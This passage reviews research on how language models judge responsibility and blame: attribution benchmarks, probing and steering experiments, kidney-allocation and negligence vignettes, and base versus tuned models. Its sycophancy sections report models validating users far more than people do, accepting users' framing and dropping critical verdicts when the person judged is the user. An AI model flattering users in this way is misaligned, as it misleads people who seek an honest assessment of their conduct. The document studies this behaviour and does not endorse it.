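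Psychologists describe the steps between these judgments differently. In Bernard Weiner's account, people ask whether the person could have controlled the cause and then look for mitigating circumstances. In Kelly Shaver's, they ask whether the person foresaw the harm, intended it and acted freely. Bertram Malle and his colleagues proposed that people consider the person's reasons if the harm was intentional. If it was unintentional, as in cases of carelessness, people ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to.

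*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* draws five dimensions from these theories:

- intention: whether the person acted deliberately, according to a goal or plan
- voluntariness: whether they acted freely, without coercion, orders or strong pressure
- foreknowledge: whether they knew what could happen, or should have foreseen it
- controllability: whether they had the practical means to prevent it
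- obligation: whether their role or relationship gave them a duty to prevent it

Intention here means intending the action, whether or not the person intends its result. Someone who deliberately orders a dish for a friend, unaware that it contains nuts, counts as acting with intention. This differs from the harmful intention in the four-case design. The closest equivalent among these dimensions is a deliberate act combined with foreknowledge, which still doesn't require a wish to cause harm.

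In one of the study's examples, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows, but orders a strike on A anyway. The soldier under the platoon leader's command also knows. The strike injures the workers. Applying the definitions gives roughly these values:

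| | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Yes | Yes, free to choose building B | No, under orders |
| Foreknowledge | Didn't know, but perhaps should have | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability | Yes, by having the buildings checked | Yes, by choosing B | Only by refusing to fire |
| Obligation | Yes, as commander | Yes, as the one choosing the target | Debatable |

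All three acted deliberately, so intention in this sense doesn't distinguish them. The platoon leader has no excuse on any dimension and should get the most blame. The soldier knew just as much but was following orders. The general's case depends on whether it was careless for a commander not to have the buildings checked first. The general might reasonably get a higher rating for responsibility than for blame, because he or she was in charge but didn't know.

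### How well models match two experts

The researchers built a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Nearly two-thirds use constructed scenarios like the artillery strike, a food allergy or a laboratory accident. The rest use rewritten Reddit posts about everyday disputes. Each question asks how much responsibility or blame one person should bear, with the options "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

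Two experts in social psychology independently labelled 8,800 questions, and the researchers kept only the 86.8 per cent on which the experts agreed. The "human" labels are therefore the shared view of two specialists on the clearer cases, and ordinary people might answer differently.

Of the 32 models, Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, matching 58 per cent of their labels. The nine models that the researchers accessed through the developers' own services averaged 54.5 per cent on responsibility and 52.6 per cent on blame. Always giving the most common answer in each part of the benchmark would score about 43 per cent on responsibility and 34 per cent on blame. The 23 open models averaged below that baseline on responsibility, at 38.6 per cent, and close to it on blame, at 34.8 per cent, but many of them are very small. The 32 models also don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

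A model can miss the experts' exact labels and still rank people in the same order. If the experts give the general, the soldier and the platoon leader "low", "medium" and "high" blame, and a model gives them "no", "low" and "medium", every label is wrong but the order is right. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between the two rankings within each constructed scenario. For the same nine models, it averaged 0.53 on responsibility and 0.64 on blame. These models matched the experts' labels slightly less often on blame than on responsibility, but their rankings were closer to the experts' on blame.

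Models agreed less with the experts about responsibility when the scenario involved a chain of command. Grok-4.3's responsibility rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.67 when the people had no special relationship, but at only 0.32 when some gave orders and others followed them. No model did clearly better than 0.32 in those scenarios. Grok-4.3's correlation for blame fell less, from 0.76 to about 0.65. Perhaps models are better at recognizing that a platoon leader acted worst than at deciding how responsible the general was for the result.

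Among the open models, agreement rose with size. The logarithm of the number of parameters accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 81 per cent in ranking agreement. But three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with seven or eight billion parameters, scored 37.8, 42.3 and 48.4 per cent on responsibility, so better training must have helped too. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 43.1 per cent. Asking them to go through the five dimensions first raised it only to 41.9 per cent.

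Some models do worse on cases in which nobody acted deliberately. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' blame labels 54 per cent of the time when the person had acted deliberately and 33 per cent when they had not. Grok-4.3 did about equally well on both (59 and 62 per cent). The scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini's errors were too harsh or too lenient, so they aren't enough to conclude that it favours intentions.

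### Shifting the five dimensions inside a model

The researchers also trained linear probes for the five dimensions on five small models of one to eight billion parameters. For the constructed scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of event absent from its training data, such as a drowning, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising familiar settings. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The probes for intention and obligation approached 90 per cent in the three larger models. Those for foreknowledge were less accurate, particularly in the two smallest models, and the accuracy of those for voluntariness and controllability varied from model to model.

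The information was already present before the models wrote any reasoning. Probes scored an average of 73.8 per cent at the end of the prompt and 71.1 per cent just before the final answer. But in the two smallest models, a classifier that saw only fragments of the scenario's wording sometimes did as well as the probes, so the probes' high scores in those models may partly reflect vocabulary.

To test whether these signals affect verdicts, the researchers pushed the models' activations along each probe's direction just before the answer. They first removed the direction's overlap with the other dimensions, since people with a duty to prevent harm, for example, may also tend to be those who could have foreseen it. Attribution theory predicts that increasing any of the five dimensions should increase responsibility and blame. A dimension passed if the verdict shifted as predicted on significantly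 more than half of the questions when compared with each of three baselines: the unedited answer, a random push of the same size, and a push from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

Pushes worked best when applied about 60 per cent of the way through a model's layers, where they passed in 33 of 50 combinations of model, dimension and type of verdict. Intention and obligation passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame, which accounts for 20 of the 33. The other three dimensions together passed in 13 of their 30 combinations. Controllability did worst across the layers tested.

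Intention was therefore among the two most reliable influences, but these results don't suggest that it outweighs obligation. The tests measured how often a verdict shifted, not how far. The researchers also measured the size of the shifts, but reported it as an average across all five dimensions. The ranking could also reflect probe quality, because a probe that reads a dimension poorly gives a poor direction to push in. And since "intention" here means deliberate action, even a large effect would not show that these models weigh a wish to harm more heavily than people do.

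The foreknowledge results fit the theory less well. In the Qwen models, pushing foreknowledge reliably shifted judgments of responsibility but not of blame. One would expect the reverse, since not knowing is a standard excuse and belief was the strongest factor in Cushman's experiment on blame. But the failure to shift blame may only mean that the push was ineffective, and larger models react strongly when a story states what a person knew.

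### Patients who contributed to their illness

That reaction is one of the main findings of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, the study of patients competing for scarce treatment. It tests 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main vignettes, the treatment is a donated kidney, and whoever misses out will probably die within a year. Patients A and B are alike except that B drinks heavily, uses drugs, smokes or has a bad diet, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. Chan and colleagues put the same questions to people in 2024.

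In the first experiment, Patient A has already received the kidney because of Patient B's habit. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes):

| Is Patient B responsible for ... | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

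The 19 configurations rated responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, almost exactly the human figure. Reasoning models also matched people on the other two questions, while non-reasoning models were about 0.3 points more lenient. Stopping after the diagnosis lowered Patient B's rated responsibility for missing out on the kidney by 0.89 points in the models and 0.79 in people, but hardly changed responsibility for the habit.

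The models' ratings also depended on whether smoking had caused the disease. In another version, the patients need a hip replacement, and smoking makes the surgery riskier but did not damage the hip. The rating of a smoker's responsibility for the disease fell to 1.75, compared with 3.77 for a smoker with kidney failure, while the rating of responsibility for smoking stayed above 4.

In the second experiment, Patient B always stops after the diagnosis and has the same prospects as Patient A. Patient B either knew of the risk to the kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. The judge decides who should get the kidney and then rates four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

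| Statement | People, all conditions | Models, all conditions | Models, patient knew | Models, no access to the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B is responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing out is B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

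People's average ratings differed by at most 0.61 points between patients who knew of the risk, patients who could easily have found out, and patients who couldn't easily have known. The models' rating of responsibility for the kidney failure fell by almost three points when the patient couldn't easily have known. The models drew little distinction between patients who knew and those who could easily have found out, which is roughly how the law treats someone who should have known of a risk. They also excused patients whom a person or an AI system had falsely reassured about the risk.

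This is some of the clearest evidence that models give more weight than people to a person's state of mind. But it concerns what patients know, and no patient in these stories intends any harm. The models may also give ignorance too much weight. Not knowing that smoking damages the kidneys is a good reason to hold Patient B less responsible for kidney failure, but it's hard to see why it should make Patient B so much less responsible for smoking. People's ratings of responsibility for the smoking changed by only 0.03 points.

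### Accepting the consequences

People and models disagreed most over what should follow from responsibility. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 per cent of people chose Patient A, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6 per cent of their answers. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which nearly always chose Patient A.

General leniency doesn't explain this well. A lenient judge should also give low responsibility ratings, but when the patient knew the risk, the models rated responsibility for the kidney failure within about 0.1 points of the overall human average. Turning on reasoning raised the models' responsibility ratings by 0.36 points for the illness and 0.56 points for missing out on the kidney, yet random allocation also rose, from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent.

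Models are less inclined than people to find fault with patients who knew the risk, and their rating is about one point below the human average. The overall gap is larger, at 1.94 points, because it includes patients who didn't know the risk, whom models excuse much more readily than people do.

The wording may matter less than the study suggests as well. Its explanation is that models accept the word "responsible" but resist "fault". A fair test needs similar patients, so one can compare those who had stopped their habit in the first experiment with those who had stopped and knew the risk in the second. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the models' ratings are:

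responsible for not getting the kidney: (2.92 − 1) / 4 = 0.48

own fault for not getting the kidney: (3.82 − 1) / 6 = 0.47

The models rate responsibility and fault almost the same. People's ratings are about 0.54 for responsibility and 0.64 for fault, so people seem readier to find fault than to assign responsibility here. The comparison is rough because the stories differ in other details.

A reluctance to penalise people fits the allocation results better, because as well as avoiding a choice, the models agree that deciding by the patient's habit would be unfair. In the written reasoning of five models, 97 per cent of the answers that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose a random draw mentioned both the responsibility and a fairness reason for setting it aside. The researchers classified these answers by keyword search, and a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to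 what produced its choice. But calling the random draw a coin flip lowered its share of choices only from 79.3 to 73.5 per cent in the models retested. Asking each question in a separate session lowered the share of random choices more, from 83 to 64 per cent, though they remained the majority.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 readily punished the strawberry farmer more after the flood, so models are not reluctant to sanction everyone. Those were older models, but the sanction was also different in kind. Punishing a farmer for three deaths is ordinary justice, whereas losing a kidney could mean dying for having smoked. A judge could hold the smoker fully responsible and still think death far too harsh a penalty.

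The pattern may also be specific to medicine, where one well-known principle is to treat patients equally regardless of whether they are to blame for their illness. It appeared for kidneys, lung cancer and hip replacement, which are all medical cases. Models do make some hard choices between patients, since Dickerson and colleagues found that they rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in things like age, dependants and general health.

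A non-medical version would help to separate these explanations. Two homeowners might apply for a single repair grant after their roofs collapse, one having ignored a surveyor's warning. If models gave the grant to the careful owner, their reluctance in the medical case would come from medical ethics or the high stakes. Varying whether the losing homeowner becomes homeless or only loses money would show which.

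### Social norms and the cost of care

The law has its own test for carelessness, which is whether the person took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Lawyers disagree about what that means. On one view, it means doing what people ordinarily do. On another, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, it means taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

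failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. If a $50 precaution would lower the chance of $10,000 in damage by one percentage point, it would prevent $100 in damage on average, so it's negligent not to take it, whether or not other people do.

Christopher Jaeger tested which view ordinary people follow. In an experiment published in 2021, participants read about four accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. Either 90 or 10 per cent of people normally took the precaution, and it was either cheap enough to be worth taking or too expensive. Participants said whether the person had been negligent and how confident they were, and the two answers together gave a score on a 21-point scale.

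Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with seven models. Each model played 99 people with different backgrounds and judged each accident in a new session. Together with a second set of runs without personas, this gave 5,529 usable answers. The table shows how much each factor raised the negligence score. The models' figures come from the runs with personas.

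| Change in the story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common instead of rare | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 |

Common practice mattered more than the burden of taking precautions for both. Six of the seven models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the same order. This conflicts with what law students learn, which is that courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as the final test. For the mother who left her son by the bath, the finding suggests that a model's judgment would depend more on whether other parents do the same than on how easily she could have taken him with her.

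Arbel emphasises that custom had a larger effect than cost in both people and models. Both effects were larger in the models, but the effect of cost was proportionally more so. Custom accounted for 82 per cent of the two effects combined in people and 69 per cent in the models, so the models were somewhat closer to the textbook view. However, the human effect of cost is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.56. At the upper end, the balance between custom and cost would be about the same in people as in the models.

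The models could have learned from legal writing, including discussions of Jaeger's article, that people condemn those who skip a common precaution. Testing them in fresh sessions doesn't rule this out.

### What models consider a reasonable amount

A judge who weighs custom and cost exactly as people do could still reach different verdicts by expecting more or less care. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for a number in each of 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times without explaining its answer.

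The models' answers mostly fell within the range that people gave, but 23 of the 25 distributions differed significantly from people's. The spread differed in 20 cases, usually because the models agreed with one another much more than people did. Nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard, which requires judging the circumstances, as a rule with a fixed threshold.

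| Reasonable amount | People, median | Models, median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on a former employee working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues think the models may favour governments and companies, though they didn't choose the questions to test for this. Some of the models' answers may come from legal rules they remember. For example, American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone who has been ordered to leave, and many landlords have to give 24 hours' notice. People who don't know those rules have to rely on their own sense of what is fair.

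The safety figure has no such obvious source, and it bears most directly on carelessness. A car maker that spends 8 per cent of its profits on extra safety features spends more than the typical model expects but only about half of what the typical person expects. If its brakes fail, the person could judge it negligent even though the model judges it careful. This is an inference, because the survey collected amounts and no judgments of anyone who fell short of them.

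Neither legal study varied whether the harm happened, so they can't explain why models rated the farmer as more negligent when there was a flood. One could find out by adding Jaeger's information to that story, telling the model that either nine in ten or one in ten nearby farms install flood protection. If the flood then stopped affecting the negligence ratings, the models had probably been using it to guess how much care was normal. If it still affected them, a missing standard of care could not be the whole explanation.

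## How models treat people's own accounts of their intentions

The cocktail story presents Cindy's belief about the drink as fact, so the judge has no reason to doubt it. In a conversation, a chatbot would have only a claim about what she believed, often from Cindy herself. People who ask a chatbot whether they were in the wrong choose which details to give and explain their own motives.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who found no bins in a park and left their rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o said they were not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable". A human respondent blamed them, because visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer may reflect a heavy weighting of intentions, but it could also be politeness.

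### Acknowledging, excusing and withholding

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the self-image people want to keep up in front of others. Telling people they did wrong threatens it. Adding "you meant well" reduces the threat because it criticizes the act rather than the person.

An answer to the person in the park could do three different things with their intention:

- acknowledge it: "You were trying to be tidy, but leaving the bags there was wrong."
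- excuse the conduct because of it: "You were trying to be tidy, so you're hardly to blame."
- withhold the verdict: "You were trying to be tidy. Next time, you could bring a spare bag."

The stated intention affects the verdict only when the model excuses the user. Acknowledging the intention changes the tone of the reply, and withholding judgment leaves no verdict to measure. These responses are easy to confuse. A researcher who counts sympathetic phrases may mistake acknowledging for excusing, and one who sorts replies by whether they blame the user will count every withheld verdict as an acquittal.

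Real leniency towards users wouldn't prove that intentions count for more either. Suppose a model takes c points off the blame whenever the person it is judging is the user:

blame = a × intention + b × outcome − c × user

Here "user" is 1 if the person judged is the user and 0 otherwise. The discount is the same in all four cases of the design, so it cancels out: the intention effect is still a and the outcome effect is still b.

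Politeness increases the intention effect only if well-meaning users get a bigger discount than ill-meaning ones. This is plausible, since it's easier to tell someone they meant well when they did. If the intention effect without the discount, a, is 2 points, and the discount is 1 point for users who meant no harm and 0.2 points for users who meant harm, the intention effect for users is 2 + 1 − 0.2, or 2.8 points. Politeness could also reduce the outcome effect if a model is gentler with users who are upset about the harm they caused.

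### How much more approving models are than people

The main research on this is about social sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to protect the user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. Many of its cases come from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose posters the forum had blamed, and paired each post with the most popular human comment. GPT-4o then marked whether each reply validated the poster's feelings or perspective, gave only indirect guidance, or accepted the poster's framing of the situation.

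On these posts, the models validated authors 50 percentage points more often than people did, were indirect 57 points more often and accepted their framing 34 points more often. The gaps were similar on 3,027 general requests for advice, where models validated the user in 72 per cent of replies and people in 22 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on the forum posts, validating authors about as often as people did and accepting their framing less often.

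Cheng and colleagues added a test of the models' verdicts, which none of these three measures records. They took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had cleared the author and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's side. The models judged only whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the disputes. The figure was 15 per cent for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sided with the narrator less.

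A one-word answer leaves no room for tactful phrasing, so this leniency is in the verdict itself. It still might not be flattery, because each version gives one side's reasons, and a judge who believed both narrators and gave their intentions a lot of weight could clear both. A judge who thought nobody was at fault could also clear both, since the permitted answers didn't include "nobody".

The 2025 version of the study also reported how often models blamed people whom the forum had cleared. GPT-4o blamed only 5 per cent of them, while Gemini blamed 47 per cent. Gemini also cleared fewer of the people the forum had blamed (18 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4o), so it seems to have been a harsher judge in general.

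Cheng and colleagues then asked the models for direct advice, even if critical. If a model had agreed with the forum and was only being polite, it should now have blamed more of the posters the forum blamed, without blaming more of those the forum cleared. Llama 4 Scout cleared 8 per cent of the posters the forum had blamed, down from 34 per cent, but it also blamed 77 per cent of those the forum had cleared, up from 38 per cent. GPT-4o came closer to the predicted pattern, clearing 41 per cent of the first group, down from 52 per cent, and blaming 10 per cent of the second, up from 5 per cent.

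Newer models still clear both sides of a dispute, and how often they do so depends on whether people use the consumer websites or the programming interfaces for developers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same posts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both routes. All four gave more indirect replies on the websites. ChatGPT also cleared both narrators more often there, by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek did so less often, at 43 per cent compared with 82 per cent through the programming interface. The posts described the same intentions each time, so a stable weighting of intentions can't explain these differences. The instructions that companies add to the consumer versions may be the reason, but Klem and Peters couldn't check.

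### A kinder tone with the same verdict

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested how far the sycophancy scores depend on tone. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments from the forum to be more "receptive" by hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective and stressing points of agreement. The rewritten comments still had to tell the posters they were in the wrong, and 97.9 per cent kept the original verdict. But their social sycophancy scores rose sharply, and almost all the comments now counted as validating. Two judges could therefore agree on every verdict and still differ by 50 points in how often they validate the user.

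Acknowledging a good intention may also be a better way to deliver blame. About 200 participants compared original replies with more receptive versions that reached the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on average, and they thought the person being judged would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who thought that person was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions at least as strongly. The improvement was only 0.13 points for replies written by models, which were already more receptive.

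### Defending and criticising oneself

Models that take people at their word should blame users less when those users defend themselves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested something close to this with 2,939 posts from the same forum. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post and 11 edited versions of it, making about 129,000 judgments of the edited versions. Three edits changed irrelevant details, two changed the point of view, and six added or replaced a sentence to push the verdict one way or the other.

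The models could blame the author, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The table shows how often an edit changed a model's original verdict, which was its most common answer in three runs.

| Original verdict | Changed after an edit |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Self at fault | 29.8% |
| Other at fault | 8.9% |

Verdicts that cleared everybody were the least stable, probably because many of those disputes are borderline. The ranking of verdicts by stability is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because the figures for "self at fault" are inconsistent. The same paper reports that this verdict changed about 9 per cent of the time after irrelevant or persuasive edits and 42.3 per cent of the time after changes in point of view. The average over the 11 edits is about 15 per cent, well below the 29.8 per cent in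 the table.

Self-critical sentences such as "I feel like I messed up here" predictably moved verdicts towards blaming the author, as did admissions that the author had behaved this way before. The largest shift, 4.3 percentage points, came from saying that other people thought the author was wrong.

Claiming innocence could make models more likely to blame the writer. Adding a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here" increased the share of "self at fault" verdicts by 1.9 points. In one post, a man worries that caffeine makes his girlfriend anxious and tries to nudge her out of drinking Earl Grey. Of four models, three originally blamed no one and one blamed her. When a claim of innocence replaced his closing question, with his concern for her unchanged, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

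The researchers suggest that models, like many people, find confessions credible and are suspicious of self-defence. The effect is small, but it probably isn't just noise, because irrelevant edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions. Another possible cause is that the edit also removed statements that conflicted with the new sentence. For example, one person's account lost the line "I felt bad for blowing up", and a judge might reasonably be harsher on someone who shows no remorse.

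These results suggest that models don't agree with whatever users conclude about themselves, but they show much less about whether models believe what users say about their intentions. A model could ignore a user's opinion about the verdict, such as "I did nothing wrong", and still accept without question a claim about what the user believed, such as "I thought the drink was alcohol-free". The models did respond to claims about the other party. Saying that the other person had done this kind of thing before was the most effective way to shift blame away from the author.

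### When nobody asks for a verdict

The same researchers gave the models 1,200 of the original and edited posts without any instructions. The share of "self at fault" verdicts fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The language model that classified the replies found no verdict in 21 per cent of those to unedited posts. That figure is probably too high, because on a test sample the classifier found no verdict in 40 per cent of replies, while human raters found none in 15 to 19 per cent.

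Withholding explains only part of the change. Among replies that contained a verdict, 775 cleared an author whom the same model had blamed when it had instructions, and 100 did the reverse. The classifier was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the author than at choosing between all five verdicts, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain this imbalance.

Without the instructions, the model no longer had an explicit order to judge, and the author of the post became the user it was talking to. Either change could have made the replies more lenient.

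### The same conduct in the first and third person

A researcher can test whether politeness makes a model lenient toward a user by describing the same facts and the same stated intention twice, once as the user's own conduct and once as somebody else's, and asking for a verdict each time. If politeness is the cause, the model should be less lenient when the user isn't the person judged.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using seven models and 200 forum posts. Each model first commented on the actions of an unnamed narrator, then received the post alone as a message from a user. Between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical verdicts disappeared when the model replied to the user. Changes in the other direction were rare.

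In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a man who was unpleasant at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury towards a conviction. When the post was presented as a third party's story, a model judged the juror's conduct highly unethical. When the juror was the user, the model's answer was only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. The juror clearly didn't mean well, so the softer answer can't be a reward for a good intention and looks more like the flat discount c.

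Information about the user's mood had a similar effect, although it didn't change what the user had intended. The models dropped critical verdicts 12.9 points more often on average when told that the user had been lonely lately. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy, so sympathy for suffering can't be the only reason.

For disputes, Li and colleagues sorted replies only by whether they implied wrongdoing, so some models that stopped implying it may have been withholding judgment. They also tested posted opinions, and there they counted replies that took no position separately. In that test, information about a user's negative mood made models more likely to avoid taking a position but rarely led them to endorse an opinion they had opposed.

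The comparison has the same flaw as removing the instructions, because the model received a request to evaluate only in the third-party version. Isley and colleagues avoided this. They rewrote posts so that "Person A" replaced "I", while both versions still raised the question of whether the conduct was wrong. Another model then compared each pair of replies. A pair scored 1 if the reply to the user assigned less fault, 0 if it assigned more, and 0.5 if the two replies reached the same conclusion. The average score is therefore:

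score = 0.5 + (share softer on the user − share harsher on the user) / 2

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were no more lenient towards the user overall. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the share of cases where it was more lenient towards the user was 12 percentage points larger than the share where it was harsher.

Politeness can still affect the verdict. When Isley and colleagues told the models to be more receptive, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models answered first and then reworded the answer, they became much more receptive, but their scores hardly changed (0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini).

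Cheng and colleagues also rewrote posts in the third person as a possible remedy for sycophancy. When the forum had blamed a post's author, GPT-4o had validated the author 76 percentage points more often than people did. The rewriting cut this gap to 32 points. But the share of disputes in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 67 to 68 per cent.

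| Comparison | Request for a verdict in both versions? | Result when the user was the person judged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 28 to 46% of critical verdicts disappeared |
| Isley and colleagues | Yes | No overall leniency in three models, slight leniency in Llama 4 Scout |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Much more validation, but little change in how often models cleared both sides |

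When the request for a verdict stayed the same, the tone depended heavily on whether the user was the person being judged, but the verdict depended on it very little. This suggests that much of the leniency Li and colleagues found comes from models withholding criticism unless explicitly asked for it. The difference may also be partly due to progress, since Isley and colleagues tested newer models. Models that clear both sides even in the third person may be accepting each narrator's story as told rather than being polite. Politeness to the user also can't explain the generous motives that models gave Dr Bauer, because he was never the user.

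### What the comparison still lacks

The results from Isley and colleagues are the best evidence against the politeness explanation, but the model that compared the replies counted two as the same if both found fault with the act, even if one was milder. In one case, a user had called a friend's opinion stupid. The reply to the user blamed them outright, while the other reply said Person A had acted only "slightly wrongly", and the model counted the two as the same. A good intention often reduces blame without removing it, and this method would miss much of that reduction.

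The other weakness is that changing "I" to "Person A" can make an excuse more believable. "I thought the drink was alcohol-free" is the speaker's own claim, but "Person A thought the drink was alcohol-free" sounds like a fact from a neutral narrator. If models are polite to users but also treat their excuses as slightly less credible, the two effects could cancel out and produce a score near 0.5. The third-person version should therefore read "Person A says they thought the drink was alcohol-free."

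In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, rewriting posts in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, even though the instructions asked for a verdict each time. Point-of-view edits moved blame away from single individuals, making both "self at fault" and "other at fault" less common. Because both verdicts declined, politeness to the author explains the shift less well than it would explain a one-sided change.

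None of these studies varied the intention, which is the largest gap. They measure whether models are more lenient towards users (c in the formula), but not whether models are more lenient towards users who meant well than towards those who didn't. Forum posts are also poorly suited to testing this, because few people who ask strangers for a verdict will admit that they meant to hurt someone.

An experiment that varies Cindy's intention, the outcome and the evidence for her intention in the cocktail story could fill the gap if it also varied who the user is. In one version, Cindy would be the user and give her own account of what she believed. In another, a mutual friend would report what Cindy says. In a third, the user would be Valerie, who drank the cocktail. In every version, the user would ask how much blame Cindy deserves.

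If politeness causes the intention effect, the effect should be largest when the user is Cindy, smaller when the user is the friend, and perhaps smallest when the user is Valerie, since being polite to Valerie could mean siding against Cindy. If the effect is the same whoever the user is, politeness isn't the cause.

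## What pretraining and later training contribute

A finished chatbot's verdicts don't show which part of its training produced them. A base model learns from text that includes court reports, novels and forum arguments in which people judge one another. Developers then train it on example answers and usually on preference data, and some add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

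If a model learns how to weigh intentions from pretraining text, the base version should already weigh them that way, and later training should change little. If it learns this from the example answers, the weighting should appear or grow when the model trains on them, and different sets of examples should produce different weightings. If it learns this from preference data, the weighting should appear or grow at that stage, and the preferred answers should be more forgiving than the rejected ones towards people who meant well.

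Both stages might also contribute, with pretraining leaving a tendency that hardly affects a base model's answers until later training brings it out. Comparing the base model with the tuned one would then show a stronger effect after tuning, even though the tendency came from the pretraining text.

### Side effects before and after tuning

The most direct evidence concerns the side-effect effect. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli compared base and tuned versions of the same models on 80 short stories, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

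The researchers sampled 283 ratings of each story from each model, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15. The gap in the table is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| Model | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: gap | Tuned: harmful | Tuned: helpful | Tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
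| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, an earlier study by Zucchelli and colleagues had 22 people rate 20 of the stories. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones. The gap of 3.15 is only a rough estimate because so few people took part. The tuned Llama and Mistral models show about half the human gap, while the largest Gemma shows nearly twice the human gap.

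Tuning also raised the ratings for helpful side effects in five of the six models. Most of them became more likely to call any foreseen effect intentional, and the increase was larger for harmful effects. The largest Gemma was the only model whose average ratings for harmful and helpful side effects moved in opposite directions.

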